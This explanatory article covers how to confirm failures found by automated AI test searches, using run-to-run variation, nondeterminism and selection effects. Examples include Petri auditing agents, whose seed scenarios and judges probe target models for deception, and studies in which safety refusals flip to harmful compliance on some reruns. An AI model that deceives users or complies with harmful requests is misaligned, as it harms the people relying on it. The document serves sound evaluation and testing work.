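# Confirming failures found by automated search: how repeated observations separate reproducible failure modes from noise

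## What an automated search reports when it finds a failure

An automated failure search uses a program to choose tests for an AI system or a simulated machine, such as a driverless car. The program proposes an input and runs the system on it, and a grader (another program, a model or a person) judges the result. The program uses that verdict to choose the next input. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, it outputs a list of inputs on which the system failed. Engineers use the list to repair the system, and auditors use it to judge whether the system is fit for release. Many AI systems behave differently when run twice on the same input, so an entry on the list may record a lasting weakness or a one-time failure. Confirming a failure means running the system on that input several more times to see how often the failure returns.

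### One search, step by step

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, built such a search for vision-language models, which take a picture and a question about it and reply in words. The search has three parts, each a vision-language model. A questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions about it. An answerer, the system under test, replies. A verifier then looks at the photograph, the question and the reply, and gives yes-or-no verdicts on whether the question was fair (grammatical, self-contained, answerable from the picture, with one clear answer) and whether the reply was correct. Jain and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs from COCO, a public image collection. One resulting question was which traffic light stands immediately to the left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it.

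The verdicts turn into a reward for the questioner. Write $V=1$ for a fair question and $C=1$ for a correct reply, and 0 otherwise. Leaving out two scaling constants, the reward is

$$R = \Delta \cdot V \cdot (1-C) - (1-V)$$

where $\Delta$ is larger the less a question resembles earlier ones. So a fair question that draws a wrong reply earns something, a fair question that the answerer gets right earns nothing, and an unfair question costs something. Reinforcement learning, a training method that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, then adjusts the questioner, while the answerer stays exactly as it was.

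With a small model in both roles, the steering raised the share of fair questions that drew a wrong reply from 32.20% for the untrained questioner to 47.58% for the trained one. When Jain and colleagues removed the $\Delta$ term, the share rose to 66.70%, but by then the questioner was repeating a narrow set of templates, such as "How many ...", that it had learned would earn reward.

The answerer replies to each question once, and the verifier judges that reply once. If the verdict is "incorrect", the program adds the question to a memory of known failures and compares later questions against that memory to compute $\Delta$. The procedure has no step that asks the answerer the same question again. For the final scores, Jain and colleagues used a different grader, Gemini 3 Flash, and checked its verdicts against those of human annotators, five per example. This adds judgments of existing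 replies but no new replies to the same questions.

### What other searches count as a find

Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) had already used reinforcement learning for this purpose in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, training a search that alters existing inputs. For image classifiers, it chose among 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and colour saturation. For programs that summarise text, it chose among 16 edits, such as adding misspellings or changing verb tenses. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, it filled in a stock prompt with a personal attribute, a profession and a place. They count an output as a failure when it scores lower than the output a person would want by more than some threshold. On AlexNet, an old image classifier, the search logged 499 failures, compared with 33 for random search.

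Each step of that search applies one change to one input and collects one score. The same change comes up many times, sometimes with a failure and sometimes without, and Sagar and colleagues summarise it by a mean and a "confidence", the inverse of the standard deviation. They calculate both from the trained search's probabilities of choosing the change, so the summary isn't quite confirmation by repeated runs. A high mean with little spread shows that the search consistently gave that change a high probability. How often the tested model fails under the change is a related but different quantity, and they describe no separate runs to measure it.

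Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, search over questions that have known answers, and arrange them in a tree. Each node of the tree holds a question, its reference answer, the reply that the tested language model gave, and a mark of 1 or 0 for failure or success. The program grows the tree by writing a new question from an old one, either a close variant (with another name or attribute swapped in) or a question on some topic that the tree has not covered yet. To pick which node to grow from, it walks down the tree, at each level taking the node with the highest value of

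$$\frac{E}{N} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions generated so far beneath the node, $E$ is the number of those the model got wrong, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the same count as $N$ for the parent node, and $\beta$ sets how much weight goes to less explored parts of the tree. The first term favors nodes where failures have been common, and the second favors nodes the search has explored little. The search gives each new question to the tested model once. If the judge, another language model, marks the reply as inconsistent with the reference answer, the search immediately adds the question to the set of failures.

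Auditing agents test a model by conversing with it. With Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a scenario. In one example, a hospital's AI system finds a memo saying that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. A model called the auditor then plays the user, invents the files and tools the scenario needs, and talks to the target model over many turns. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user.

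Petri has no fixed threshold for what counts as a find. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the ones that stand out, though for a case study of whistleblowing Anthropic counted only transcripts that scored 9 or 10. In the pilot, five auditor models each ran all 111 seeds once and five judges scored every transcript, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores per target. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses the same design with 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, which produces 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. It also has a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that version 3.0 came out in May 2026, as Anthropic passed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

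Petri runs five conversations from each seed, or two in the later version. Each auditor writes its messages during the conversation, so no two conversations send the target the same messages, and any particular exchange in which the model lied happened only once.

Testing each input once is sensible during a search because it lets the search cover more inputs. Huang and colleagues allowed 500 new questions for each tested model, and repeating each question ten times would have limited the same 500 runs to 50 questions. Anthropic presents Petri as a fast way to find where closer investigation is worthwhile, and warns against treating it as a benchmark. It is a mistake to read the output of a search as a list of established facts about the model.

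### Runs as independent trials

An *observation* is one run of the system on one input, together with the verdict or score for that run. A *candidate failure* is an input that failed at least once during the search and has not been tested again. Everything that the searches above call a failure, a failure case or a discovered failure is a candidate failure. The *failure rate* of an input is the probability $p$ that one run on it fails, with the system, its settings and the grader held fixed. A *failure mode* is a pattern of error that recurs across related inputs. Huang and colleagues also require the failures in a mode to share a mechanism or a cause. Sorting candidates into modes is a separate task.

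They write the model's reply as $f_\theta(x)$ and the failure mark as a function of $x$, which leaves out the failure rate by implying that a question either fails or doesn't. That is nearly true for an image classifier with fixed weights. But a language model usually draws its words at random from a distribution, so the question determines only a probability of failure, and the mark describes a single run.

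The simplest model that respects this treats runs like tosses of a biased coin, with a different coin for every input. Run $j$ on input $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, independently of all other runs. If $K_i$ is the number of failures in $n$ runs, then

$$P(K_i = k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p_i^{\,k}\,(1-p_i)^{\,n-k}$$

and the average number of failures is $np_i$. An input with $p_i = 0.5$ fails five times in ten runs on average, but it fails exactly five times only about 25% of the time, and three times or fewer about 17% of the time. With a single run there is very little to go on. An input with a failure rate of 0.95 fails on its first run nineteen times in twenty and an input with a rate of 0.05 does so once in twenty, and after that one failure the two entries on the list look the same.

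The fraction $E/N$ in the tree search is called the "empirical failure rate", but it is measured across different questions, not repeated runs of the same question. If six of the ten questions under a node failed, all ten might have a failure rate of 0.6, or six might fail every time and the other four never. One run per question can't distinguish these cases. A second run of the same ten questions probably would, because the same six would fail again in the second case, while a somewhat different set would most likely fail in the first.

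With auditing agents, we have to decide what counts as the input before we can estimate $p_i$. If the input is a seed instruction plus a choice of auditor, a run includes everything the auditor writes, and $p_i$ describes the two models together. If the input is the exact sequence of messages up to the target's last turn, a run is one fresh reply to that sequence, and $p_i$ describes the target alone. Both are reasonable to measure, but they can differ a great deal, so "it fails 30% of the time" means little without specifying which one it refers to.

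Independence means that, once $p_i$ is known, the result of one run carries no information about the result of another. It doesn't matter here that the search picks its inputs in the light of earlier verdicts, because the model is about repeated runs on an input somebody has already picked. (The run that put the input on the list is a different matter, since a failure there was the condition for getting on.) What does matter is anything that ties the repeated runs to each other. Some servers cache replies and return the stored one whenever an identical prompt arrives, in which case ten observations are ten copies of one. Requests that go out together may land in one server batch, on the same hardware under the same load, and share whatever is peculiar to it. If every pair of runs has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs determine the failure rate about as precisely as

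$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs would. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.2 are worth between three and four. With a cache the correlation is 1, and ten runs are worth one.

An agent that keeps a memory causes a worse problem, because the formula no longer applies. If the agent saves notes or files, its second run starts from what the first one left behind, so the probability of failure changes from run to run. Switching off the cache, spreading the runs over time, and resetting the agent to the same state before each run fixes these problems.

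Petri's output contains two more dependencies of this kind. Branches that follow a rollback share all the conversation before the branching point, and the auditor chooses the new branch because of how the old one went. Also, when five judges score one transcript, they are all grading the same run. The 2,775 scores come from 555 conversations, which in turn come from 111 scenarios.

### What "is this failure real?" can mean

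In the example of the traffic light beside the train, the answerer might pick out a light and the verifier might mark the reply as wrong. A sceptical engineer who asks whether that failure is real could mean three different things.

The engineer may want to know whether the system failed at all, since the answerer may have picked the right light and the verifier misread the photograph. To find out, someone has to check the recorded reply against the photograph. Rerunning the answerer does not help much, because a verifier that misreads the photograph once may well misread it every time, and its error would then look like a reproducible failure of the answerer.

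Or she may accept the verdict and want to know how often the answerer gets this question wrong. That depends on $p_i$, which she can estimate by asking the same model the same question about the same photograph repeatedly and counting the wrong answers.

Or she may want to know whether the model has trouble with compass directions and left and right in general, not just with this photograph and this train. To find out, she needs to test it on new photographs and wordings.

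How often a model fails on one question doesn't show how general the weakness is. A model might fail a question on every run because of one odd reflection in one photograph, and never fail on anything like it again. A model might also mix up left and right in one run out of twenty, on practically any photograph. That weakness would be quite general, even though no single question would look like a dependable failure.

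Published results often support one claim about a failure but are worded as if they supported another. Jain and colleagues report failure rates by skill. On questions about recognising traffic signs from one of their trained questioners, the smallest answering model was wrong 59.6% of the time and the largest 40.7%. If the grading is sound, these rates are decent evidence that the models have trouble with traffic signs across many related inputs, though the questioner was trained to find hard questions, so the models would presumably fail less often on ordinary ones. The rates don't show whether a model that failed on a particular question would fail on it again.

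## Why the same test can pass once and fail the next time

If a system passes a test and then fails it on the same input, something else changed between the two runs. It may have been the model's choice of words, a rounding error on the server, a file left on disk by an earlier run, or the timing of a simulated car. Rerunning the test shows the effects only of things that can vary between runs. If something stays fixed, such as a random seed or a cached reply, its effect will look like a constant property of the system.

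### Random words and rounding errors

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score $z_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token at random with probability

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose only two tokens are in play, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal's score is higher by 1. At $T=1$ the model starts to answer 27% of the time, at $T=0.5$ it does so 12% of the time, and as $T$ approaches 0 it practically never does. The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. A rerun with a new seed redraws every word, while a rerun with the old seed repeats the old draws.

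At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, yet in practice the replies to the same prompt often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains the reason in detail. Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it evaluates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

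According to Thinking Machines, the calculations that produce a language model's reply rarely depend on which of a graphics chip's many parallel cores finishes first. A large matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines therefore argues that the usual explanation for why the order changes, that the cores finish in an unpredictable sequence, is mostly wrong for language models.

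A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program splits a sum between cores and adds up the parts at the end. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

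The laboratory also released routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies with standard server software and one with the new routines.

A rerun at temperature 0 produces different rounding errors only if the load on the server has changed. Ten reruns may all return the same output if sent in a row to an otherwise idle machine, but may differ if spread over a working day.

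### What a pooled failure rate leaves open

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) measured how often a model fails when given the same prompt repeatedly. In the first phase, one small model (Google's Gemma-3N-E4B) answered each safety prompt 100 times at each of three temperatures. Across all prompts, about 5.5% of replies were failures at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The failures included explicitly harmful replies and cases where the model should have refused but didn't. Broadwater takes the 5.5% failure rate to show that unsafe behaviour is random even at temperature 0.

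A pooled failure rate doesn't by itself show that the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time, because it mixes different prompts, as the fraction $E/N$ does in the tree search. If there were 200 prompts, 11 that failed every time and 189 that never failed would also give a rate of 5.5%, even though no prompt's result varied between runs.

In the study's second phase, four models answered about 225 prompts three times each at temperature 0. The average failure rate was 14.4%, and 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs never failed, so 18.3% failed at least once. The failure rate would also be 18.3% if every pair gave the same result all three times. The gap of 3.9 percentage points comes from pairs that failed once or twice, and its size implies that these were between 6% and 12% of all pairs. Another 7% to 12% of pairs failed all three times. Verdicts therefore did vary at temperature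 0, but a large part of the failures came from pairs that failed every time.

Broadwater also checked that each combination of prompt and temperature had exactly 100 "unique samples", and takes this as confirmation that the variability comes from the model. Whether it does depends on what "sample" means. If a sample is a stored record, the check rules out that the program saved the same record twice, but a server could still have returned one cached reply 100 times. If a sample is the text of a reply, then every prompt drew 100 different texts at temperature 0, which is hard to believe. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, compared five replies per prompt at temperature 0 and found all five identical to the last character for 73.4% of prompts with one model and 17.6% with another, though neither was the model in Broadwater's first phase. Even 100 different texts could all be refusals,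 so counting unique samples can't show whether the verdict varied.

Broadwater reports that the estimated failure probability starts near zero after a few runs, rises, and levels off after roughly 20 to 50. This is odd because, if runs are independent and the failure rate is fixed, the expected fraction of failures is the same after one run as after a hundred. The chance of having seen at least one failure, $1-(1-p)^n$, does rise with more runs. For a failure rate of 5%, it is 5% after one run, 40% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. If the reported rise is systematic, either the runs weren't independent trials at a fixed rate or the curve tracks something other than the fraction of failures.

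Larsen counts prompts directly. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A prompt "flips" if its replies don't all get the same label. These are the shares of prompts that flipped across the five seeds at a single temperature:

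| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts flip across all twenty runs, but this includes prompts whose label changed because the temperature changed. The table is closer to what a rerun at fixed settings would show. At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, so the remaining causes of flips are rounding errors and the judge itself. Larsen traces at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 to the judge.

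Some flips are only between a partial answer and a refusal. Counting partial answers as refusals cuts the average share of prompts that flipped, over all twenty runs, from 24.9% to 11.4%. However, the share of prompts that can flip is probably higher than the share that did, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has only about a 23% chance of producing both outcomes in five runs.

The flips also cluster by topic. With Llama, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that models' replies vary more where the boundary of harm is unclear. That fits the two-token example above, where small disturbances change the result only if the scores are close.

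### What earlier runs leave behind

An AI agent that works through a browser or a command line depends on more than its model. A website may be down, a search engine may return different results, or a software package may have been updated between runs. The testing itself causes some of the changes, because each run can alter the machine the next one starts on.

Software engineers have long dealt with *flaky tests*, which pass on some runs and fail on others although nothing in them changed. In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) ran the test suites of open-source Java projects 4,000 times each and found 107 flaky tests. They used a fresh virtual machine for every batch of 100 runs.

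Most of these failed very rarely. The mean failure rate was 2.7%, the median was below 0.5%, and the lowest was 0.025%, or one failure in 4,000 runs. At a rate of 0.5%, ten reruns have less than a 5% chance of showing even one failure. (These are tests that had survived in working projects. As Lam and colleagues say, developers would probably have rewritten or removed the ones that failed often.)

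Some of the tests seem to fail at random, but anyone who knew how many times the suite had already run could have predicted every result. Three tests in one project each claim a port, a numbered connection point on the machine, and mark it as used by creating a file that nothing ever deletes. The code allows 152 ports, and fifty runs of the suite use up 150 of them. In the 51st run, two tests get the last ports and the third fails. From the 52nd run onwards, all three fail. Since each virtual machine lasted for 100 runs, the tests ended up with failure rates of 49%, 49% and 50%.

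Another test has a time limit of 1.5 seconds. It failed in 39.1% of runs when run alone and in 10.9% when run as part of its suite. Java speeds up code that a program uses heavily, and in the suite, earlier tests had often run the relevant code enough for Java to speed it up before this test started. Of the 98 tests that Lam and colleagues could compare across at least three orders of the suite, 70 had failure rates that differed significantly between orders.

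Rerunning a suspicious test by itself can change the failure rate being measured. When Lam and colleagues ran each of the 107 tests alone 4,000 times, only 50 both passed and failed. Four others failed every time, and the rest never failed. A rerun on a used machine inherits the machine's existing state, while a rerun on a fresh machine always starts from the same state. Sampling the states that an earlier search created therefore requires recreating them deliberately.

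### Timing and physics in driving simulators

Test results can vary between runs even in a simulator, where the engineer controls the whole world. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) tested two simulators: CARLA, a detailed one built on a video-game engine, and MetaDrive, a much lighter one. In CARLA, they ran 128 driving scenarios ten times each, using the same driving model with frozen weights. They counted infractions of eight rules, such as colliding with vehicles or running a red light, and called a scenario potentially flaky if the counts differed between runs. Forty scenarios (31.3%) met this definition. In MetaDrive, with a different driving model, none of 200 scenarios was flaky, but only after they had made sure that the simulator restarted properly before each run.

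The extended study, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2026), used a newer version of CARLA and a benchmark of 220 short routes, again with ten runs each. In CARLA, 96 scenarios (43.6%) were flaky, compared with 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive. The scenarios, the simulator version and the list of rules all changed between the two studies, so the rise in CARLA from 31.3% to 43.6% isn't evidence that the simulator got worse. A scenario also counts as flaky if the car hits one vehicle in the first run and two in the second, although it failed both times. The share of scenarios that pass on one run and fail on another may therefore be lower than 43.6%.

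To find where the variation starts, Osikowicz and colleagues recorded everything the driving model received and did at each time step, and looked for the first point at which two runs of a scenario differed. In CARLA, runs diverged within the first three observations in 217 of the 220 scenarios. In MetaDrive, runs diverged in only 71 of 1,500 scenarios, and in 58 of those they did so by the second observation. They conclude that the main cause is the way the simulator sets up a scenario, although they measured when the runs diverged, not why. The likely reasons they give are parallel tasks that finish in varying order, rounding errors, code that reads the computer's real clock instead of the simulated one, and game engines designed more for speed than repeatability.

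They also measured how quickly runs drift apart, and report that in CARLA the similarity between two runs drops below 10% within 12 simulated seconds. Small differences are enough to cause this drop, because the measure multiplies the similarities of all observations and actions so far. After 12 seconds there are about 480 of them, so an average similarity of 99.5% brings the product below 10%.

Small differences between runs can still lead to very different outcomes. In one scenario from the 2025 study by Osikowicz and colleagues, the test car meets a red car at a four-way stop. Depending on slight differences in position, it gets through safely, hits the red car, gets stuck in a deadlock, or gets stuck and then forces its way through with several collisions. Rerunning a test in CARLA introduces such differences even when the engineer doesn't want them.

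Some simulators also include randomness by design. Osikowicz and colleagues give the example of background drivers that choose their actions at random, with probabilities taken from real traffic. The engineer can fix the random seed to repeat the drivers' behavior, or change it to get new behavior.

A language model that plays a user or an auditor, as in Petri, also samples its words at random, so a full rerun resamples both sides of the conversation. Replaying the auditor's recorded messages avoids this only for the target's next reply, because if that reply is new, the auditor's next recorded message may not make sense.

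### Variation that users will also meet

Some of this variation belongs to the system, so users encounter it too. If a chatbot runs at temperature 0.7, its users get randomly drawn words just as the testers do. Rounding differences that depend on server load also affect users, because they share servers. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of its replies to some question, that rate is a property of the product and shouldn't be dismissed as noise. Users can also ask again. For the 454 prompt–model pairs that produced full compliance at least once in twenty runs, Larsen calculated that someone would need about two attempts to get it in the median case.

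Other variation comes from the test apparatus alone, and only this is noise in the strict sense. The clearest example is a CARLA scenario in which a software bug lets the car drive straight through a street barrier. Osikowicz and colleagues saw this happen in the replay of every run, but the simulator's collision sensor reported anywhere from zero to five collisions. The leftover port files are another example, as long as the product never runs in that environment.

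Whether a source of variation is an artefact of the test or a genuine defect depends on how people will use the system. Random word choice at temperature 1.0 is an artefact if the product runs at temperature 0. A slow first response after a restart is an artefact if the real service keeps running, but a genuine defect if it restarts for every customer. Variation from a simulated user is only partly an artefact, because real users also differ from one another, though not necessarily in the same ways.

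Engineers should remove variation that comes from the test apparatus where they can, by resetting machines, repairing sensors and controlling how the simulator starts. They should keep and measure the variation that comes from the system being tested. Fixing the seed is useful for debugging because it can reproduce a failure on demand, but it also makes a failure that users would see one time in twenty look like one that happens every time.

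The car at the four-way stop shows both kinds of variation. CARLA's rounding errors exist only in the simulator, but real cars also never arrive at a junction in exactly the same position twice. A tiny shift in position can turn a safe crossing into a crash, which may well be a real weakness of the driving model. But how often it crashes in ten reruns depends on how far CARLA happens to shift the cars. To get a failure rate that applies to real roads, an engineer would have to make the simulator deterministic, then deliberately vary the starting positions over the range seen in real traffic.

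## Why a search tends to pick out accidents

A search tries many inputs and keeps the ones with the worst results, so it tends to pick out inputs that did badly by chance. Variation between runs would do little harm if engineers picked inputs at random, because some would look worse than they are and others better, and over many inputs the errors would cancel.

Write $X_i$ for the result of one run on input $i$, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and split it into two parts:

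$$X_i = p_i + e_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the failure rate and $e_i$ is the luck of that particular run, which averages zero over many runs. The argument assumes that $e_i$ varies from run to run, that the search tries many inputs, and that it keeps only those with a high $X_i$. An input can have a high $X_i$ because its failure rate is high or because its luck was bad, so the inputs the search keeps will have, on average, a higher failure rate than the rest and worse luck than usual. If someone runs them again, their failure rates stay the same but their luck averages zero, so the results tend to improve. This upward bias in results picked for looking extreme is the *selection effect*.

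All three premises are necessary. If the system always gives the same result for the same input, there is no chance error for the search to select. If an engineer tests one input and reports the result whatever it is, or tests 10,000 and reports them all, the errors still average zero.

### The best of several noisy estimates

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated the size of this bias for business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, by the same amount. There is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the analyst will recommend an overestimated option.

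Their main example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and would be about 3.85 with 10,000 options.

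The bias doesn't depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any unbiased estimates. Let $v$ stand for true values and $\hat v$ for estimates, let $a$ be the option with the highest estimate, and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \hat v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $a$, and the second because $a$ has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero because the choice of $b$ doesn't depend on the estimates. So the left-hand side, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, averages zero or more.

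A blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), adds that the analyst's choice may still be sensible. Picking the option with the highest estimate is often the best anyone can do, but it is a mistake to believe the estimate. The same applies to the results a failure search lists.

### Ten thousand inputs, one run each

Suppose a search tries 10,000 inputs on a chatbot. Of these, 100 fail 60% of the time and the other 9,900 fail 5% of the time. The search runs each input once and lists every failure.

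On average, the list will contain 60 of the frequent failures ($100 \times 0.6$) and 495 of the rare ones ($9{,}900 \times 0.05$). That makes 555 candidates, of which only 11% are frequent failures. Every one of them failed in one run out of one. If an engineer reruns all 555 once, about 36 of the frequent failures and 25 of the rare ones will fail again, so the failure rate falls from 100% to about 11%. (That both figures are 11% is a coincidence.)

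The search is still useful, because it raises the share of frequent failures from 1% of the inputs to 11% of the list. An input picked at random would fail 5.6% of the time, and the candidates fail about twice as often. But an engineer who worked down an unsorted list would spend eight out of nine repairs on inputs that nearly always work. The search also missed 40 of the 100 frequent failures because those inputs happened to pass.

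The same calculation works for any mix of failure rates. An input gets onto the list with probability $p_i$, and once there it fails again with probability $p_i$. The average failure rate on rerunning is therefore

$$\frac{\sum p_i^2}{\sum p_i} = \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average failure rate of all the inputs tried and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the failure rates. If all inputs have the same failure rate, the variance is zero and the candidates are no worse than the inputs that passed. The more the inputs differ, the more a single failure says about the one that failed.

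### Retrying until something fails

A search can make the problem worse by trying the same input several times. If an input fails 5% of the time and the search tries it up to 20 times, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. In the example above, a search that did this with all 10,000 inputs would list nearly all 100 frequent failures, but also about 6,350 of the rare ones. Frequent failures would then make up only 1.6% of the list. On rerunning, the candidates would fail 5.9% of the time, only slightly more often than inputs picked at random, because nearly any input will fail if the search tries it often enough.

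In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023; published in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2024), Amini, Naseri and Nejati measured how repeated runs change what a search finds. They used two driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, in five set-ups. In CARLA they tested three systems: the built-in autopilot; Pylot, which combines several neural networks with a conventional controller; and Transfuser, in which a single network controls the car. In BeamNG they tested the built-in autopilot twice, once in a small town with traffic and once on a single-lane road with no other vehicles.

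They generated 1,000 random scenarios for each set-up and ran each scenario ten times, with the random seeds and other settings fixed as far as the simulators allowed. For Transfuser they generated only 100 scenarios, because each run took twelve minutes. The table shows how often a scenario passed on some runs and failed on others.

| Requirement | CARLA autopilot | Pylot | Transfuser | BeamNG, town | BeamNG, empty road |
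|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 6.0% | 1.2% | 40% | 66.9% | 0.9% |
| Keep clear of other vehicles | 6.6% | 6.4% | 4% | 74.4% | not tested |
| Keep clear of fixed objects | 16.3% | 0% | 0% | 32.8% | not tested |
| Reach the destination | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 22.7% | not tested |

Two of the researchers also watched videos of 40 scenarios whose scores varied. Only one scenario showed something physically impossible, a road that vanished under the car. The others showed erratic steering or ordinary driving that varied slightly between runs, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others.

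Amini and colleagues then compared two random searches on three of the set-ups. One ran each scenario once, and the other ran each scenario ten times and kept the worst score, so it counted a scenario as a failure if even one run failed. With Pylot, the single-run search found 19 scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle and none with lane violations, while the search with reruns found 66 and 12. They say in their summary that the search with reruns detects significantly more failures, "ranging from 12 to 888", but those are its total counts for each requirement, not the increases.

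Both searches covered 1,000 scenarios, as did the table, which lists 64 and 12 for Pylot. If these are the same scenarios, only two of the 66 failed in all ten runs, and none of the 12 did. The reruns made the list three and a half times longer, mostly with scenarios that usually pass.

The results for the other two set-ups are harder to interpret. With CARLA's autopilot, the search with reruns found 645 scenarios where the car came too close to another vehicle, but only 66 scenarios changed verdict between runs. The remaining 579 or so must have failed every time. A search with one run per scenario should have found them too, but it reportedly found none. In the BeamNG town, 328 scenarios failed the fixed-object requirement at least once, and all 328 supposedly also passed at least once. Yet the search with single runs found 325 failures, almost as many, which suggests that these scenarios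 fail on nearly every run. Scenarios like that would often fail ten times out of ten. At least some of these counts must be wrong or come from runs that weren't comparable.

Amini and colleagues regard the longer list as an improvement, and for some purposes it is, since a car that hits a cyclist in one simulated run out of ten deserves attention. But keeping only the worst of ten runs can't confirm a failure, because it ignores the other nine, even if the car passed them all.

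Rerunning every scenario also takes a long time. A Pylot run takes 5.6 minutes on average, so 10,000 runs take about 39 days on one machine. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which scenarios would give different results when rerun. A search that reran only those scenarios needed 3,631 runs, though the worst scores it found weren't quite as bad.

### Lucky parents in evolutionary search

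Many searches are evolutionary, meaning they make new inputs by altering earlier ones that scored well. If an input's high score was luck, the search will spend its next runs on variations of an input that isn't especially likely to cause a failure. Better candidates will also have to beat the lucky score.

This is a familiar problem with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts solutions into cells by how they behave and keeps the highest scorer in each cell. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) explains that the standard version evaluates each solution once, so a lucky solution can replace a better one. The recorded score in each cell is the highest of many noisy scores, as in Smith and Winkler's example. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers used MAP-Elites to find controllers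 for a simulated hopping robot. The stored controllers did worse than their recorded scores when the researchers replayed them.

The same thing happens with language models. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for ways to chain small language models together to write code. When the researchers ran the main configurations five times each, scores were 5–7% lower than in single runs. The search tested each generation on only 25 programming problems, so one lucky solution raised a score by four percentage points. The configuration that did best in the repeated runs didn't come from the search that had reported the highest score.

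An obvious remedy is to rerun the parent whenever the search compares it with a new input. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) describes this as common practice, because it stops one extreme result from having a lasting effect. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) describes a version that needs fewer runs, in which the search reruns a stored solution only when a challenger loses to it. A challenger replaces the stored solution only if it still scores better after the same number of runs. Challengers keep losing to a solution with an inflated score, so the search keeps rerunning that solution until its average comes down.

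But rerunning parents can slow the search down by more than the time the extra runs take. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved this for a simple search that holds one string of $n$ zeros and ones, changes it at random, and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. In one version of the noise, one random digit is misread in a fraction $q$ of evaluations.

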